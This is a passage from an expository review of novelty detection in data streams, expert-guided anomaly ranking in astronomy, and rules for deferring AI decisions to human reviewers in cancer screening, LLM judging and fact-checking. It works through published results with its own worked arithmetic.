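*MINAS* (De Faria, de Leon Ferreira Carvalho and Gama, 2016) describes an algorithm of the same name for data streams, where cases arrive continuously. The algorithm sets unknown cases aside and later looks for groups among them.

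MINAS starts with labelled cases and groups each class separately into small clusters (100 per class worked well in tests). For each cluster, it stores the number of members, the sums needed to calculate a centre and a radius, and the time the last member arrived. The radius is a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' distances from the centre. Together, the clusters of a class can cover an irregular shape.

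New cases then go through these steps:

1. MINAS finds the cluster with the nearest centre. If the case lies within that cluster's radius, it gets the cluster's label.
2. Otherwise, MINAS marks the case as unknown and puts it in a buffer with a time stamp.
3. When the buffer holds enough cases, MINAS sorts them into new clusters.
4. It checks that each new cluster has enough members and is cohesive.
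5. If a valid cluster lies close to a known one, it becomes an extension of that class and takes its label. If not, it becomes a new pattern with a number for a name.
6. Members of invalid clusters stay in the buffer until they are older than a set limit, when MINAS deletes them as probable noise.

The test of cohesion in step 4 is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}>0,$$

where $a$ is the spread of the new cluster around its centre and $b$ is the distance from that centre to the nearest known one. A cluster with a spread of 2 at a distance of 8 scores 0.75 and passes. MINAS also retires known clusters that have stopped receiving cases, but it keeps them in a second memory so that it can recognise an old pattern if it returns.

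In one version of MINAS, an expert names the numbered patterns by labelling the case at the centre of each new cluster, and the whole cluster takes that label. The expert labels only one case per cluster, but that label can be wrong for many others. Suppose MINAS forms a pattern from 50 cases of one new class, and the expert names it. If 200 cases of a different new class then fall inside the same cluster, they all get the wrong name, because MINAS doesn't send that cluster to the expert again.

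The setting that needs the most care is the distance in step 5 that separates an extension from a new pattern. If it is too small, every gradual change in a known class produces a new pattern for someone to name, and if it is too large, new classes are absorbed into known ones. The second error occurred on an artificial data set with 20 classes, where MINAS correctly marked new cases as unknown but then assigned groups of them to known classes. This is arguably worse than never detecting them, because the known class now covers the new region and later cases of the same kind get the wrong label without passing through the buffer.

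MINAS builds on an idea from Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009). In *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams*, they detected new classes by measuring how cohesive the unlabelled cases were and how well separated from the training cases. They noted that previous stream classifiers could recognise a new class only after someone had identified it by hand and supplied labelled examples.

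Masud's group developed the approach into ECSMiner, which uses several classifiers together and replaces the worst of them as labels arrive. It assumes that every case eventually gets a correct label, which is unrealistic for an office that can review only a tenth of its cases. It also treats everything new in a given period as one class. MINAS can work without later labels and can separate several new classes that appear together. When de Faria and colleagues ran a version of ECSMiner without later labels, it declared many more new patterns than MINAS. But it made fewer errors on the 20-class data, because it could not mistake a new class for an extension of a known one.

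### A class too rare to declare

Both methods need enough similar cases in the buffer at the same time. Suppose a new kind of injury accounts for one report in 5,000, the system deletes an unknown report after another 20,000 reports arrive, and a group needs at least 20 members. The buffer then holds an average of 20,000 ÷ 5,000 = 4 reports of the new injury, so the system will almost certainly never declare the class.

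If the reports arrive independently, the number in the buffer follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, and the chance of finding 20 or more at any given moment is about one in 100 million. Yet an office with 100,000 reports a year would receive about 20 reports of these injuries annually, enough to form a group, but it would delete most of them before the rest arrived.

The buffer would hold 20 of them on average only if it covered 100,000 reports. For a 95% chance of holding at least 20 at a given moment, it would need to cover about 140,000, or nearly 17 months of work. The office could instead accept groups of four, which would be in the buffer more than half the time. But if 1% of ordinary reports also look unfamiliar, the buffer would hold about 200 of those as well, and four cases would sometimes resemble one another by chance. It might take less work to archive expired cases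 and search the archive for groups once a year.

An outbreak is much easier to find. Twenty cases in one week would form a group immediately, even if the injury never occurred again. Detection depends on how quickly the cases arrive, and the required rate can be very high under software's default settings. By default, *Minas*, an open-source implementation of the algorithm, requires 10 cases for a cluster and uses a 100-case window for deleting old ones. A class that arrives steadily then has to make up around 10% of the stream to be detected.

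### Counting the unknowns

These systems are hard to score because new classes appear during the test and the systems number the groups they find instead of naming them. *Evaluation of Multiclass Novelty Detection Algorithms for Data Streams* proposes a table that compares the true classes with the system's answers, grows over time, and has a separate column for unknown cases. The evaluator then matches each group to a true class, which in the MINAS tests was the class that contributed the most members to the group.

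Here is an invented example, in which C is the new class and the evaluator has matched pattern 1 to it:

| True class | Answered A | Answered B | Pattern 1 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,000 cases) | 930 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| B (500 cases) | 15 | 465 | 0 | 20 |
| C (100 cases) | 10 | 5 | 45 | 40 |

The system answered 1,490 cases and got 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 3.4%. For class C, it answered only 60 cases and got 15 wrong, an error rate of 25%. It put 6.9% of all cases in the unknown column, but 40% of class C cases.

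A developer could lower the error rate by marking every difficult case as unknown. Splitting the cases into hundreds of tiny patterns would also lower it, since a pattern with only one case always matches that case's true class. The error rate therefore means little without the unknown rate for each class and the number of patterns.

### A test on changing data

*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) compared five ways of recognising new cases, using 150 synthetic data streams. Each stream had 40,000 cases with 50 numerical features, in batches of 200. Each stream began with two known classes, and five, seven or nine more appeared later. A new class made up 20% of each batch while it was present. Komorniczak also varied the distance between classes.

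The four competitors were MINAS, ECSMiner, a one-class classifier and a simple baseline that flagged any case on which an ordinary classifier's confidence was below 0.9. They had correct labels for the first batch only. Komorniczak's own method, OWADD, used no labels. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each case and then reconstructs it. The network tends to reconstruct unfamiliar cases badly, so OWADD flags a case if the size of its reconstruction error was rare among known cases.

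These are the results for streams with nine new classes:

| Method | New cases caught: classes close | Medium distance | Far apart | Known cases wrongly flagged: far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.9 | 47.1% | 55.8% | 53.8% | 4.2% |
| MINAS | 4.8% | 30.1% | 87.1% | 2.0% |
| ECSMiner | 51.1% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 34.3% |
| One-class classifier | 73.2% | 94.3% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| OWADD | 41.3% | 68.9% | 94.6% | 14.8% |

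Even when the classes were far apart, the confidence baseline missed nearly half the new cases. Every other method improved greatly as the distance between classes increased. The baseline probably did poorly because well-separated classes make the classifier more confident everywhere, including in the regions where new classes appear.

MINAS was almost useless when the classes were close, presumably because new cases fell inside the clusters of known ones. It produced the fewest false alarms when the classes were far apart. The one-class classifier caught nearly all the new cases but also flagged half the known ones, which is unsurprising because its settings allowed up to half the training data to lie outside the boundary. OWADD had the best average rank when Komorniczak weighted known and new cases equally, but its lead over ECSMiner was not statistically significant. All the methods had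 their settings tuned to these streams, so they would probably do worse on real data.

A 20% share is also generous. If the detection rates for well-separated classes held for the injury that occurs once in 5,000 reports, MINAS would catch about 17 of the 20 new cases among 100,000 reports and wrongly flag 2,000 familiar ones. ECSMiner would catch all 20 and wrongly flag about 34,000. More than 99% of the cases in either store would be familiar ones.

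Komorniczak did test scarcer classes, with shares from 5% to 30%, but in a separate experiment where the methods only had to signal that the stream had changed, not identify the new cases. New classes were harder to detect when they were scarce, and harder to detect than shifts in the known classes. Even the 5% class was 250 times as common as the injury in the example.

OWADD saves memory by storing one error value per case instead of 50 features. But an expert can't name a group of cases from their error values, so an office using OWADD would have to keep the original cases elsewhere. Komorniczak acknowledges that MINAS and similar methods can tell several new classes apart, which requires the extra memory.

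### Letting experts rank the oddities

*Astronomaly* (2020) describes a tool for astronomers who have too many images to look at and don't know exactly what they hope to find. It ranks individual objects by how unusual they are and shows the top ones to an astronomer, who scores how interesting each one is. A second model learns from these scores and re-ranks the rest. The re-ranking accounts for this model's uncertainty, so kinds of object that the astronomer has never seen can still rank highly. In the original tests, one or two hundred scores, which took a few minutes, were enough for good results. The tool also ranked many image faults and chance alignments of galaxies as anomalies.

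Etsebeth, Lochner and colleagues (2023) applied it to 3.9 million galaxy images in *Astronomaly at scale*. After the expert scoring, 1,635 of the top 2,000 objects (82%) were anomalies, but 1,609 of these were candidates for galaxy mergers, a familiar phenomenon. Eight more were candidates for strong gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of one galaxy bends the light of another behind it. The other 18 had highly unusual shapes and had not been identified before. Inspecting the top 2,000 thus yielded about one previously unidentified object per 111 images.

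Many rare objects never reached the ranking. Etsebeth and colleagues cut the survey's catalogue of 871 million suitable sources to a manageable size by removing those that were too small, too faint or of poor quality. When they tested these rules on 342 known lens candidates, only 87 passed, and the size rule alone excluded 244. They looked for a rule that would keep most lenses and still shrink the data enough, but didn't find one.

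*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) tested Astronomaly against two newer tools, Protege and PineForest. Protege learns the user's interests with a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and it suggests both promising and uncertain objects. PineForest uses a collection of random decision trees and replaces those worst at separating the user's anomalies from ordinary objects. The user labelled 100 objects with each tool, then inspected its next 100 recommendations without training it further. The targets were variable stars in a data set of 430,431 brightness records, and merging or disturbed galaxies in a data set of 283,354 galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope.

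| Tool | Variable stars: first 100 | Next 100 | Disturbed galaxies: first 100 | Next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 86 | 19 | 22 |
| PineForest | 78 | 56 | 70 | 43 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 3 | 29 | 23 |

The tool that performed best on stars performed worst on galaxies. Astronomaly did especially badly on the brightness records. Its user labelled 54 of the first 100 objects as image or data faults, and 97 of the next 100 objects it recommended were also faults. Extra labels didn't reliably improve results. PineForest found 70 disturbed galaxies when it started without labels, but only 54 to 62 when it started with 100 labels from an earlier run.

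The ranking of the tools also depends on whether already catalogued stars count as useful finds. Protege found the most variable stars, but most of them were already in catalogues. Over all 200 objects, PineForest found 39 uncatalogued candidates, Protege 15 and Astronomaly 12. PineForest is therefore the better choice for an astronomer looking for new variable stars.

In a larger search, one person inspected 10,000 Euclid images, the first 1,800 with Protege and the rest with PineForest, and found 799 unusual objects, or about eight per 100 images. The inspector sorted them into eight categories created during the search. Two people then reviewed the results. They removed 31 of the 327 objects in the four most specific categories and moved several others, including five supposed lenses that they reclassified as ring galaxies. They kept all 472 objects in the looser categories, which covered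 the stages of galaxy mergers and "peculiar" systems. The peculiar group held 202 objects that fitted no other category, about a quarter of all the finds, and was a leftover class similar to the one that held the COVID-19 reports.

The final list had 29 lenses or lens candidates. Nine were not in the published catalogues that Sreejith and Nichol searched, which is roughly one possible new lens per 1,100 images. All nine are among the less convincing candidates.

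The rate of eight finds per 100 images also leaves out labelling done before the search. Sreejith and Nichol first labelled the most anomalous 5% of a larger set, about 16,000 objects, to train a filter for image faults. With those included, the yield drops to about three per 100. They had no random sample of images for comparison, so they couldn't measure how many unusual galaxies the search missed or how much better it did than chance. They describe the results as candidates, not as a complete or unbiased catalogue.

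### The price of waiting

Unlike galaxies, many cases can't wait for a second look. At 100,000 reports a year, the twentieth example of the rare injury would arrive after about a year, even if the office never deleted anything. By then, the first 19 people would have needed some answer, and the store would not have helped provide it.

If the office has a person decide every flagged case immediately and stores only a copy, then at MINAS's rates from the synthetic test, reviewers would check about 2,000 cases a year to see 17 examples of the new injury. At £5 a review, each example costs nearly £600, which might be worth paying for a new disease but not for a new kind of sprain. The reviewer may also fail to recognise the first few examples, since one unfamiliar report among a hundred false alarms doesn't look like the start of a pattern.

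Once a group has a name, the office can correct the cases in the store. But the classifier will have confidently given other cases the wrong label, about three in this example, before anyone knew the class existed. Those cases are in the ordinary records, and the office will find them only if it searches its past decisions for the new class.

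## Simulations on past cases

The easiest way to test a deferral rule is to simulate it on cases that people have already judged. A researcher runs the classifier on these cases and then applies the rule. The classifier's answer counts for each case the rule keeps, and the reviewer's original answer counts for each case it defers.

Suppose a breast clinic wants to test a rule that defers scans with an AI score between 0.2 and 0.8, and has these four records:

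| AI score | Reader's decision at the time | Outcome | Answer that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Call back | No cancer | AI: clear | Right |
| 0.10 | Call back | Cancer | AI: clear | Wrong |
| 0.40 | Call back | Cancer | Reader: call back | Right |
| 0.95 | Clear | Cancer | AI: call back | Right |

The reader got two of the four right, and the combination gets three. With thousands of records, the clinic can repeat the calculation for every possible rule without changing anyone's care.

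Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, write the combined error rate at coverage $\tau$ as

$$\text{joint error}(\tau)=R_m(\tau)+R_h(\tau),$$

where $R_m$ counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and $R_h$ counts the reviewers' errors on the rest, both as shares of all cases. At $\tau=1$ the AI decides everything, and at $\tau=0$ people do. If the confidence scores are useless, the error rate moves in a straight line between those two points. If they are good enough, the curve dips below both.

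### How CoDoC learns what to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard early example, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC is an add-on for a diagnostic AI that a hospital can't modify. To train it, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case, but not the image. Once trained, CoDoC needs only the AI's score.

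CoDoC is a simple form of learning to defer. It looks for the scores at which clinicians did better than the AI, and the user chooses how much to value sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) against specificity (the share of healthy people cleared). Let $\lambda$ be the weight on sensitivity and $1-\lambda$ the weight on specificity. At a score $z$ where the AI would say "no cancer", the advantage of deferring is then

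$$A(z)=\lambda\,p(z,\text{call back}\mid\text{cancer})-(1-\lambda)\,p(z,\text{call back}\mid\text{no cancer}).$$

CoDoC defers to clinicians at the AI scores where the benefit of deferring outweighs the harm. Where the AI would say "no cancer", deferring catches the cancers that clinicians found at that score but adds their false alarms. Where the AI would say "cancer", deferring avoids the false alarms that clinicians would have cleared but loses the cancers they would have missed.

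For example, suppose the two weights are equal and the AI says "no cancer" for scores of 0.3 to 0.4. If clinicians' call-backs in that range included 4% of all the cancers and 0.5% of all the healthy women, CoDoC would defer all cases in that range to clinicians. If their call-backs below 0.1 included 0.2% of the cancers and 2% of the healthy women, it would accept the AI's answer there.

A small data set may contain only a few cancers at each score, so CoDoC spreads each past case over nearby scores to smooth the estimates. Without smoothing, many cutoffs can do equally well on the past cases. Smoothing made almost no difference on the large UK data set, but it helped on a US set with only 26 cancers for tuning.

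### What the 66% counts

The UK test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two readers interpret each mammogram in this programme, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
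| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

In the headline result, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone when it deferred to double reading, with the same false-negative rate and 66% less work. The preprint's detailed figures imply a somewhat smaller reduction of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, and rounding can't fully explain the gap between this and the 25% figure.

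CoDoC detected about 283 of the 414 cancers and double reading about 280, but CoDoC could have missed some that double reading found while catching others. The similar detection rates therefore don't establish the claim by Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, that the reduction came "without missing any true positives".

The 66% is the fall from 2.1 to 0.7 reads per woman. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe it as cutting the number of cases a clinician has to read by two thirds, which is about right if deferred cases need the usual number of reads. It also means no person would look at roughly two thirds of the mammograms.

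Neither figure measures reading time. If a deferred mammogram takes a minute to read and the others take 30 seconds, removing the easier two thirds saves only half the time. The financial saving would be even smaller, because the women called back still need the same tests.

Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload. Their figures show higher specificity but lower sensitivity, with about 13 fewer of 414 cancers detected. Their statistical test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, which a screening programme might not accept.

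### When deferral has nothing to add

The tuberculosis simulation used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to decide who needed a genetic test for the disease, and the results of that test served as the correct answers. CoDoC was trained on half the cases and tested on the other half, with five commercial AI systems and three radiologists.

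CoDoC raised specificity for three of the systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points and required about one human read for every three or four people. It brought no significant improvement for the other two.

Dvijotham and colleagues then trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges. Even so, it barely improved on the two strongest AI systems, so more training data wouldn't have helped. This is a useful check for a hospital to run before it buys a deferral system, because a rule that fails on the cases it was trained on will also fail on new ones. A good result proves very little, since the rule has already seen the answers.

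### Uncertain mammograms in Germany

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues used a simpler rule with two thresholds and referred mammograms with AI scores between them to a radiologist. They developed their AI on data from six German screening sites and also tested it on 82,851 mammograms from two others.

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. Together they reached a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms. An AI that is worse overall can still improve the combined result if it is better than the radiologist on the cases it decides.

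The thresholds could be set to favour a lower workload or better detection. At the setting with the lowest workload, the AI correctly cleared 74% of the mammograms and the combination had a sensitivity of 86.8%, slightly below the radiologist's. At the setting with the best detection, the AI cleared 45%, sensitivity rose to 93.3%, and specificity fell to 91.0%.

But this result compares the combination with one reader before the consensus meeting, while CoDoC's main result is against the whole double-reading process. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found, so the two readers together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. At a sensitivity of 89.8%, the combination would have missed about a tenth of those cancers.

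The 63% workload saving also depends on how radiologists would use the system. In the proposed design, they receive a prefilled normal report for each cleared mammogram and make the final decision. The simulation assumes that they accept every report. Their decision would add little oversight unless they looked at each image first, and doing so would eliminate much of the saving.

### Thirteen screening studies

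*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations, covering about 1.03 million screening examinations. In triage designs, where the AI's score determines how many people read a mammogram, the number of detected cancers hardly changed (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07) and call-backs fell by 11%. When the AI instead replaced one of the two readers, detection was again similar, but the number of call-backs varied widely.

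Sossavi and colleagues note that researchers chose the threshold in each triage study to preserve the programme's historical sensitivity, which partly explains why the studies agree closely on detection. Two of the five pooled triage studies, including the German one, also compared the AI workflow with a single reader, although the review describes the comparator as double reading. MASAI, the only randomised trial among the five, found 20% more cancers.

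Sossavi and colleagues say that triage cut initial reads by 44% to 70%. This range leaves out one of their own triage studies, in which the AI dismissed only 19% of the mammograms.

They also warn that replacing a reader with AI may just move the work to arbitration. In one Australian simulation, arbitrations rose by about 300%, from roughly 5% of examinations to 20%. But per 100 women, the programme would save 100 reads and add only 15 arbitrations, so an arbitration would have to take nearly seven times as long as a read to cancel the saving.

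### Would reviewers have decided the same way?

Every simulation on past cases assumes, as learning to defer does, that reviewers would make the same decisions if they saw only the deferred cases. In cancer screening, reviewers would see fewer women than usual, a larger share of them would have cancer, and the reviewers would know that an AI had not cleared them.

A small change in readers' behaviour could remove CoDoC's main benefit. CoDoC reduced false positives by 0.8 percentage points while deferring about a third of the women to readers. If readers called back an extra 2.4 of every 100 healthy women in that third, the reduction would disappear.

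Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on readers whose decisions were not in its training data, and it improved every reader's sensitivity or specificity. This is good evidence that the rule transfers to other readers, but it doesn't test the assumption, because these readers had also worked through ordinary lists.

Simulations sometimes need a decision that nobody made. Suppose both readers cleared a mammogram, but the AI flags it. The new workflow would send it to arbitration, but the records contain no arbitration decision because the readers agreed. Several simulations use the second reader's decision instead. According to Sossavi and colleagues, Marinovich and colleagues found in 2025 that simulated arbitration underestimates the effects on both cancer detection and call-backs. So a simulation can be wrong even if every reader behaves exactly as before.

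*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) includes changes in behaviour in the calculation. The study used 114,229 mammograms from one US institution, with 864 cancers diagnosed within a year. It simulated an AI that rules out low-risk mammograms so that no radiologist reads them. At one threshold, the AI ruled out 75% of the mammograms, including 223 with cancer. Radiologists had missed 82 of these, so the AI would have led to 141 more missed cancers.

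The remaining quarter contained 66 cancers that radiologists had originally missed. With fewer mammograms to read and a higher share of cancers among them (one in 45 instead of one in 132), they might find some of these. If they found a fraction $g$, the number of additional missed cancers would be

$$141-66g.$$

A stricter threshold ruled out only 36% of the mammograms. The net loss was then 30 cancers, and 129 previously missed cancers remained on the radiologists' list.

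| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now find | Change in missed cancers: 36% ruled out | 75% ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +30 | +141 |
| 10% | +17 | +134 |
| 30% | −9 | +121 |
| 70% | −60 | +95 |

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that radiologists could do 36% less reading without missing more cancers. This assumes that radiologists find 30% of the cancers they used to miss. Bernstein and colleagues chose the 30% figure for illustration and say the true figure is unknown. The break-even point is about 23%.

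The scenarios also assume that radiologists can only improve. At the stricter threshold, radiologists had correctly called back 686 of the women with cancer who remained on their list. If they missed 2% of those, about 14 more cancers would be missed. They might also call back more healthy women. On the other hand, the 36% threshold would have spared 2,444 healthy women a call-back, and the 75% threshold would have spared 5,803.

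### Cancers missing from the records

Researchers can count a missed cancer only if somebody eventually finds it. The first reader in the English data had a sensitivity of 63%, the average German reader 87%, and the readers in a New York data set also used to test CoDoC 97%. Some of this difference may be real, but the English study counted cancers found within 39 months, the German study counted only those that screening had found, and the New York study counted those confirmed by biopsy within 120 days. The 97% also appears to be based on only 30 cancers, of which the readers found 29.

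In the rule-out simulation, radiologists had also missed 82 of the 223 cancers that the AI ruled out. Without a year of follow-up, these women would have counted as healthy, and the AI would have appeared to rule out only 141 cancers. Simulations without follow-up therefore leave out the AI errors that people also made.

Missing follow-up can also make the AI look worse. If the AI flags a cancer that both readers missed and nobody records the later diagnosis, the correct warning counts as a false alarm. So although missing follow-up makes absolute error rates look too low, it can bias a comparison in either direction. Only seven of the 13 studies in the meta-analysis linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry.

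Excluding women without follow-up doesn't fully solve this. Leibig and colleagues required a normal follow-up for their healthy cases, and acknowledge that this requirement may exclude women who dropped out of screening or had reached their last appointment.

### Thresholds chosen after seeing the answers

A researcher who tries every threshold on the test cases and reports the best result will usually overstate performance. The best point on a joint error curve can never be worse than the AI alone or the reviewers alone, because the curve includes both.

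Suppose an AI and a doctor each judge 80% of 278 patients correctly, their mistakes are independent, and the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Using the best confidence threshold for these patients to choose between the two would still be about two percentage points more accurate, on average, than either alone. That gain would be due to chance and would disappear with the next 278 patients.

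Konuk and colleagues replayed ultrasound examinations of ovarian tumours that 66 doctors had assessed, with about 14 doctors per examination. One of their test sets had 278 patients. For each of several kinds of AI, they reported results at the coverage that worked best on the test data. Doctors and AI together did better than either alone. On images from unfamiliar machines, the F1 score rose by about 4% with 75% less of the doctors' time. Having so many doctors per patient reduces the role of luck, but the results are still the best case. The best coverage ranged from 60% to 95% depending on the method, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold set on one hospital's data may not suit another.

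In the meta-analysis, one Turkish study set its threshold using the test data. It reported 101 detected cancers, compared with 68 under standard reading, by far the largest gain among the studies where AI acted as an independent reader. The choice of threshold may not explain the whole gain, but it makes the figure hard to trust. Leibig and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their thresholds on separate data. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points on that data and by 2.6 points at the two new sites.

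### Language models that judge other models

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses records of people's past choices to decide when to accept the model's judgment. Its system starts with a cheap model and escalates to a stronger one if the first model's confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains without passing the case to a person.

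They also measured how often a tuned threshold fails. They picked the threshold at which GPT-4 just met a target of 85% agreement with people on past cases, then tried it on the remaining cases. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, GPT-4 met the target on the remaining cases only 54% of the time.

Their method leaves a margin for bad luck. If the model disagrees with people on 10 of 100 accepted cases, the observed rate is 10%, but a true rate of 15% would still produce 10 or fewer disagreements about one time in ten, so the method uses 15%. It starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it until this pessimistic estimate would exceed the limit. As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, the error rate on accepted cases then stays within the limit with a chosen probability, here 90%.

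In the same test, the full system met the 85% target in 91% of the splits and decided 63% of the cases. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people about 78% of the time.

To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues show the model examples of several people's preferences and check whether its verdict changes from person to person. With five of these simulated people, the method reached the 63% coverage and cost about 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4, and coverage fell only to 61%.

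The cases on which the system abstained were also harder for people. In a test with a 90% target, an average of 82% of human judges agreed with the majority on those cases, compared with 90% on the others. If the system passed those cases to a single reviewer, other reviewers would often dispute the answer.

Jung and colleagues also tested the guarantee on less familiar cases. They set thresholds using answers from some chatbots and applied them to answers from others, and the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time. When there are more than two possible answers, higher confidence doesn't reliably mean more agreement with people, so *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows the choice to a shortlist. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to factual questions. The model looks up more information if its confidence is low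 and flags the case for a person if that doesn't help.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from replaying a cascade that started with a model called JEV and used three other low-priced models as further judges. The cascade saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge, because the other models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A confidence threshold would not have escalated those errors, and a second opinion from these models would rarely have corrected them.

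## Experiments with human reviewers

Experiments, unlike simulations on past cases, can measure how people's decisions change when they know an AI has sorted the cases, see the AI's answer, or get a different mix of cases.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used the task of deciding whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind can also set off a camera. A group of AI models scored each image, and a rule deferred images in one band of scores, about 1% of the total, to people. In a project with 109,000 images a month, people would check about 1,000.

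The researchers recruited the 198 participants online. Each participant practised on ten images with the AI's help, then judged 80 images, 20 under each of four conditions. Depending on the condition, the screen showed the AI's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, both or neither. The AI had deferred on all 80 images, but the participants didn't know this.

| What the screen showed | Correct answers |
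|---|---|
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| Deferral and prediction | about 59% |
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% |

Based on the published averages, telling people about the deferral raised accuracy by about 3.0 percentage points, and showing them the prediction lowered it by about 2.4 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who knew about the deferral expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people took. Two experts who work with Serengeti images took the same survey, and both did better when they knew about the deferral.

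The prediction did harm because people copied it when it was wrong. On images that the AI misclassified, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, versus 50.6% in the other conditions. They copied the prediction more when they were unsure of their own answer. Compared with seeing neither message, seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when it was right. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already tended to agree with the AI on the images it got right, so seeing its prediction could help less on those images.

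These effects are small for the system as a whole. If the AI defers 1% of images, a 3.5-point improvement on those images corrects 35 answers in 100,000. With the same improvement, a system that deferred a third of its images would correct nearly 1,200.

### Where people do better than the AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true (65.4% were). They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, gave a probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these probabilities.

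The analysis rests on one function,

$$V(x)=\Pr(\text{the person is right}\mid\text{the AI's assessment is }x),$$

where $x$ is the probability of "true" that the person sees. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability $\max\{x,1-x\}$. At $x=0.2$, for example, answering "false" is right 80% of the time. If $V(x)$ is higher than this, a person should decide the case, and if it is lower, the system should automate it. An office can estimate $V(x)$ by showing people the AI's assessments and checking their answers. It doesn't need to know whether they were lazy, biased or well informed, because $V(x)$ already includes the effects of all three.

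In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and got 73.5% right. Following the AI every time would have scored 73.3%. The totals are nearly equal, but people and the AI did well on different statements:

| AI's probability of "true" | Accuracy of following the AI | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

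People beat the AI when $x$ lay between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying its answers. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer.

The participants' main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's excessive trust in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would raise accuracy by only 0.1 points. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it relies on further assumptions about how people combine evidence.

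People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when $x$ was 0.5. This did little damage overall. The clearest loss was on statements that the AI rated below 0.25, where people's own evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 points less often than when they didn't see the AI's assessment.

In the second stage, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. The table also includes full automation for comparison. The times in the table are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

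| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its assessment on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people don't see its assessment on the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact AI assessment | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
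| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The most accurate arrangement took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. For every 1,000 statements, it got 16 more right than full automation and took about 5.6 hours of human work. That is 21 minutes for each extra correct answer, which would be well worth it for a medical diagnosis but perhaps not for a trivia question.

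Hiding the AI's assessment made no significant difference once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about. $V(x)$ is fairly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so people gain little from knowing exactly where in that range a statement falls. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the assessment, because when people couldn't see it, the system also automated a slightly wider range of statements and told people that 57% of the remaining ones were true. The assessment was much more useful when people had to decide every statement. It raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, because the AI was confident about many of those statements.

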